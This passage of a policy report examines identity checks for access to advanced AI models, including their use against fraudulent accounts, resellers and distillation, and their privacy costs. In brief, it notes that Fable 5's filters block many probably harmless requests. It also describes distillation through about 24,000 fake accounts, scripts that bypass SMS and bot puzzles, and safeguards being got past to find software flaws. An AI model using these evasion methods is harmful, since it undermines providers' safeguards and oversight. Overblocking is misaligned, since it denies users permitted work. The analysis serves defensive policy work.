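The employer therefore needs to confirm that the same person appears each time. NIST's highest level does this by keeping a biometric sample from the identity check and comparing it with the person who later collects the login device. An employer could compare a photo from the identity check with the person at the interview, then with the person who collects the laptop and security key, which would be handed over in person. A worker in another country couldn't collect them, and an accomplice wouldn't match the face from the interview. This may be too expensive to do for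 every remote job, but the cost is small for a job with access to model weights.

### Verifying someone before a reset

The same problem arises when an employee or customer who has lost a security key asks for a reset. NIST requires services to state when they will verify a person's identity again, and gives account recovery as an example.

If the company compares the new selfie only with the document that the caller shows, an attacker can forge a document with the employee's name and the attacker's own face. At the error rates in the DHS test, 1,000 such attempts would get the attacker into about nine accounts with Microblink's system and 138 with Incode's, even if a security key protected every account. If the company instead compares the selfie with the photo from the original check, the attacker also needs a convincing copy of the employee's face.

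That works only if the company did an original check and kept the photo, which is sensitive data. Many customer accounts have no verified identity behind them, so a passport shows who the caller is but not whether the account is theirs. NIST recommends encouraging people to register at least two login methods at the start, so that fewer of them need resets.

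## Should access to powerful models require verified identity?

The evidence for requiring identity checks is much stronger for a few dangerous abilities than for ordinary chatbot use. Checks make it expensive to open thousands of fake accounts, but someone with enough money can still pay real people to pass them. Honest users also lose some privacy.

### Who asks for what

OpenAI began asking some API customers for identification in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the original rule. To use the most advanced models, an organisation needed someone with a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Singh reported in Business Standard that OpenAI's stated aim was to reduce unsafe use.

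OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. Depending on the product, OpenAI may ask for a personal ID, business records or both.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals show a government ID through Persona Identities, an identity verification company. Biometric Update adds that OpenAI also runs "know your customer" checks, like those that banks make, and checks the health of the applicant's device. Applicants must be at least 18 and live in a region where the programme is available. Companies and governments apply separately, and an administrator must submit a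 company's application.

The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* describes OpenAI's two current tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes some safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. For one of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires further approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list.

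Anthropic announced its own checks, also through Persona, in April 2026. Users need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying a company provides its registration details as well as their own ID. Since 8 July, the privacy policy for Free, Pro and Max accounts has covered age or identity checks, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry.

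Google doesn't seem to have published a comparable rule for Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group instead describes looking for the network patterns of account resellers and disabling malicious accounts. New Google Cloud customers must register a payment card to get free credit. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* suggests that Anthropic's decision may prompt Google and Microsoft to restrict their services further.

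### Did the government drive these checks?

US limits on particular models came after Anthropic's identity checks, so they can't have caused them. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved security partners. Anthropic had announced its work with Persona two months earlier, and it published its new privacy policy on 8 June, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

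Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* speculated that Anthropic wanted the checks to bring the two models back. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, denied any link, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, and the dates support his denial.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Some reports claimed Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with compulsory ID checks, but Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) withdrew that claim. Anthropic's published commitments to the government cover testing, information sharing and research, but not identity checks.

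The existing checks would not have been enough to enforce the order. Gizmodo points out that most US driving licences don't show citizenship, and foreign nationals can get them. Many people also reach Claude through their employer's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which foreign staff could use the models indirectly, through internal tools or AI agents.

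The government has had more influence over which organisations get the strongest models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had started to decide which companies could use new models. A White House official said the administration doesn't approve releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration still hadn't published its framework. None of this explains why Anthropic might ask an ordinary user for a passport, but another order based on nationality would give providers a strong reason to start recording users' nationality.

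### Would identity checks have stopped the fake accounts?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They allegedly trained their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US congressional committee about DeepSeek's employees.

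Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. These spread the requests over many accounts on Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced any that Anthropic banned.

A rule of one verified account per person would have made this much harder. The reseller would have needed 20,000 people and could not have reused anyone whose account was banned. With only 1,000 accounts, the developers would have had to send more than 16,000 exchanges through each one instead of about 700, which would have been easier to notice.

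The identity requirement probably wouldn't have stopped a developer with plenty of money. At a hypothetical $50 each, paying 24,000 people to pass the check would cost $1.2 million, or about 7 cents per exchange. A check on Anthropic's own website would also have missed the accounts on other cloud platforms.

Anthropic responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most, but didn't describe the new checks. For these routes, proof that the university or company exists may be more useful than an applicant's passport.

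In May 2026, Google described two groups it links to China, one of which had tried to use a public script that opens premium AI accounts automatically. The script was supposed to get past text-message verification and the puzzles that block bots, then cancel the subscription immediately. Requiring an identity document and a selfie would probably defeat the script, because each account would need a new identity and a matching face.

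The other group used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a shared pool. An identity check wouldn't prevent this, because someone can verify an account honestly and then share it. Google doesn't say how many accounts either group obtained.

Free trials attract fraud on a similar scale. Kirk describes an AI video service that received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses in one month. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* dates the same attempts from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, but "2023" is probably a misprint for 2026. Each address made about 418 attempts on average, so a limit per address would have blocked most of them without requiring anyone to verify their identity. Fraudsters could then rent more addresses.

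An identity check could make the smaller frauds unprofitable. Poison Claude, the reseller that relies on free credits, used accounts with $100 of Amazon credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token. Each account earned it $5 to $15, which might not cover paying someone to show their ID. Start-up credits are worth much more. Google offers up to $350,000, which would bring in $17,500 to $52,500 at the same rates, enough to pay for a convincing fake company.

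Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey at sign-up, a feature it sells, and argues that bots can't create passkeys in bulk. That argument holds only if the website requires approved hardware, since software can create passkeys too. Okta hasn't seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but fraudsters have little reason to use them while most services accept a password.

### What honest users give up

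Anthropic's users have to trust Persona as well as Anthropic. Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic's staff can view them there, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says that it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on them, that Persona encrypts the data, and that its contracts allow Persona to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. These protections are sensible, but they can't undo a leak, and a customer can't replace their face the way they can replace a stolen API key.

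In February 2026, security researchers found 53 megabytes of Persona's source code on a public web address that belonged to its service for US government agencies. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement* (2026), a forum post with an AI-written summary of the findings, the code could run 269 kinds of check, including one that compares selfies with pictures of politicians, and could send reports of suspicious transactions to the US and Canadian authorities. Customers could keep lists of faces for up to three years, whereas OpenAI's privacy policy set a limit of one year.

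The exposed files were program code, and the summary mentions no leaked documents or selfies. The researchers didn't establish that data from OpenAI's checks went into government reports. A feature's presence in the code also doesn't show which of Persona's customers use it. Gizmodo's statement that Persona had been checking users' biometric data against government watchlists therefore goes further than this evidence.

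The researchers found a Persona web address, in use since November 2023, whose name contained "openai-watchlistdb". This suggests that OpenAI was screening people against a list well before it announced ID checks for API customers, but it doesn't show whose list it was. Persona's failure to keep its own code private is also worrying because the company stores passports. Discord, a messaging service, dropped its plan to use Persona for age checks after the controversy.

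Some people will fail the checks because they don't have the right document. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse expired IDs, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs such as a driving licence on a phone. People with valid documents can fail too, as about 4.6% of honest applicants did in the previous section's example.

Anthropic gives users several attempts to verify their identity, offers a help form if those fail, and lets them appeal bans. OpenAI is stricter in that its staff can't override or explain a result, although customers who fail keep the access they already had.

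On OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card, after which the organisation couldn't try again. Another customer complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that they passed Persona's check in August 2025 but still didn't get access. Two complaints aren't enough to establish how common these problems are, but OpenAI has admitted that its own verification error led it to remove some individual members from Daybreak Blue. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

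Verification also ties a person's legal name to their conversations. This could discourage a dissident, a journalist's source or someone asking about an abusive partner, even if nobody looks at the records. Forrester lists easier tracking of users' activity as a benefit for Anthropic. Anthropic promises not to share identity data for marketing, but it will hand the data over in response to a valid legal demand, so the promise offers little comfort to someone who fears their own government.

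Shihipar said the checks would affect only a small subset of users, but people who need anonymity can't tell whether they will be among them. Anthropic refers to "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks". OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* mentions only occasional compliance and security checks, and allows no exceptions. Both companies have a good reason to keep their fraud signals secret, since criminals who knew them would avoid setting them off. But they could still publish a full list of the features that require ID, so customers know before they depend on one.

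Identity checks have limited effect because users who object can go elsewhere. Forrester expects some to switch to other providers or to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without showing ID. The June order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Moonshot has released other Kimi models as open weights, so requiring ID for Fable 5 would hardly have kept this ability from criminals.

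Identity checks are therefore most useful for abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers owe much of their rapid progress to distillation. If so, stopping fake accounts would also keep those abilities scarce for longer.

### Narrower designs

A provider doesn't have to choose between checking everyone and checking no one. The table compares a universal check with three narrower designs.

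| Design | Reseller with 20,000 ordinary accounts | Criminal seeking a restricted cyber model | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | Needs thousands of real people | Needs a false or borrowed identity | Must show ID |
| Check people only for risky abilities | Unaffected | Needs a false or borrowed identity | Shows nothing |
| Verify organisations | Affected only if every account must belong to one | Needs a fake company or a careless real one | Depends on an employer for access |
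| Prove one fact without a name | Needs thousands of real people | Needs a borrowed credential, and is hard to trace | Reveals only that fact |

Daybreak checks individuals' identities only for access to risky capabilities, so the checks don't cover misuse that looks harmless. For instance, Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Its purpose becomes clear only when the prompt is repeated across hundreds of accounts.

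The provider also has to recognise risky requests from people it hasn't verified. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests, and the version it introduced after the June order blocks even more during routine coding. These mistakes affect unverified users. This is still the best design for dangerous abilities, because it asks for ID where one person's misuse could seriously harm others.

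Verifying organisations requires fewer personal documents, since an employer already knows who its staff are. But the provider then has to trust the employer to choose suitable users and remove people who leave. Independent researchers have no organisation to vouch for them, and criminals can register companies. A business check may also involve someone's personal ID, as when Anthropic asks a company's representative for a photo ID. OpenAI's advertising customers need only a business check.

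The last design uses a digital credential that can prove one fact about its holder:

1. A government office or bank checks the person's identity once and puts a signed credential on their phone.
2. The AI company asks a single question, such as whether the user is over 18 or a citizen of a particular country.
3. The phone produces a mathematical proof that a trusted issuer has signed the answer. The proof doesn't include a name or document number.
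4. The phone also calculates a code from a secret in the credential and the company's web address. The same person always gets the same code on that site, so the company can limit them to one account or ban them. Other sites get different codes and can't use them to compare records.

With such credentials, Anthropic could have let US citizens who log in directly keep using Fable 5 in June, without learning their names. It would still have had trouble verifying the citizenship of people who use Claude through other companies' software.

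This design makes misuse harder to investigate. If someone used an account to attack a hospital, the AI company could close the account but couldn't tell the police who owned it. People could also rent out their credentials with less fear of getting caught. Anyone who couldn't get a credential would still be excluded. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to change their rules, since neither accepts digital IDs.

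Providers could use different kinds of verification for different risks. An anonymous proof that each applicant is a separate person would be enough for free credits. A full identity check is easier to justify for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, because investigators may need to find whoever misused it.
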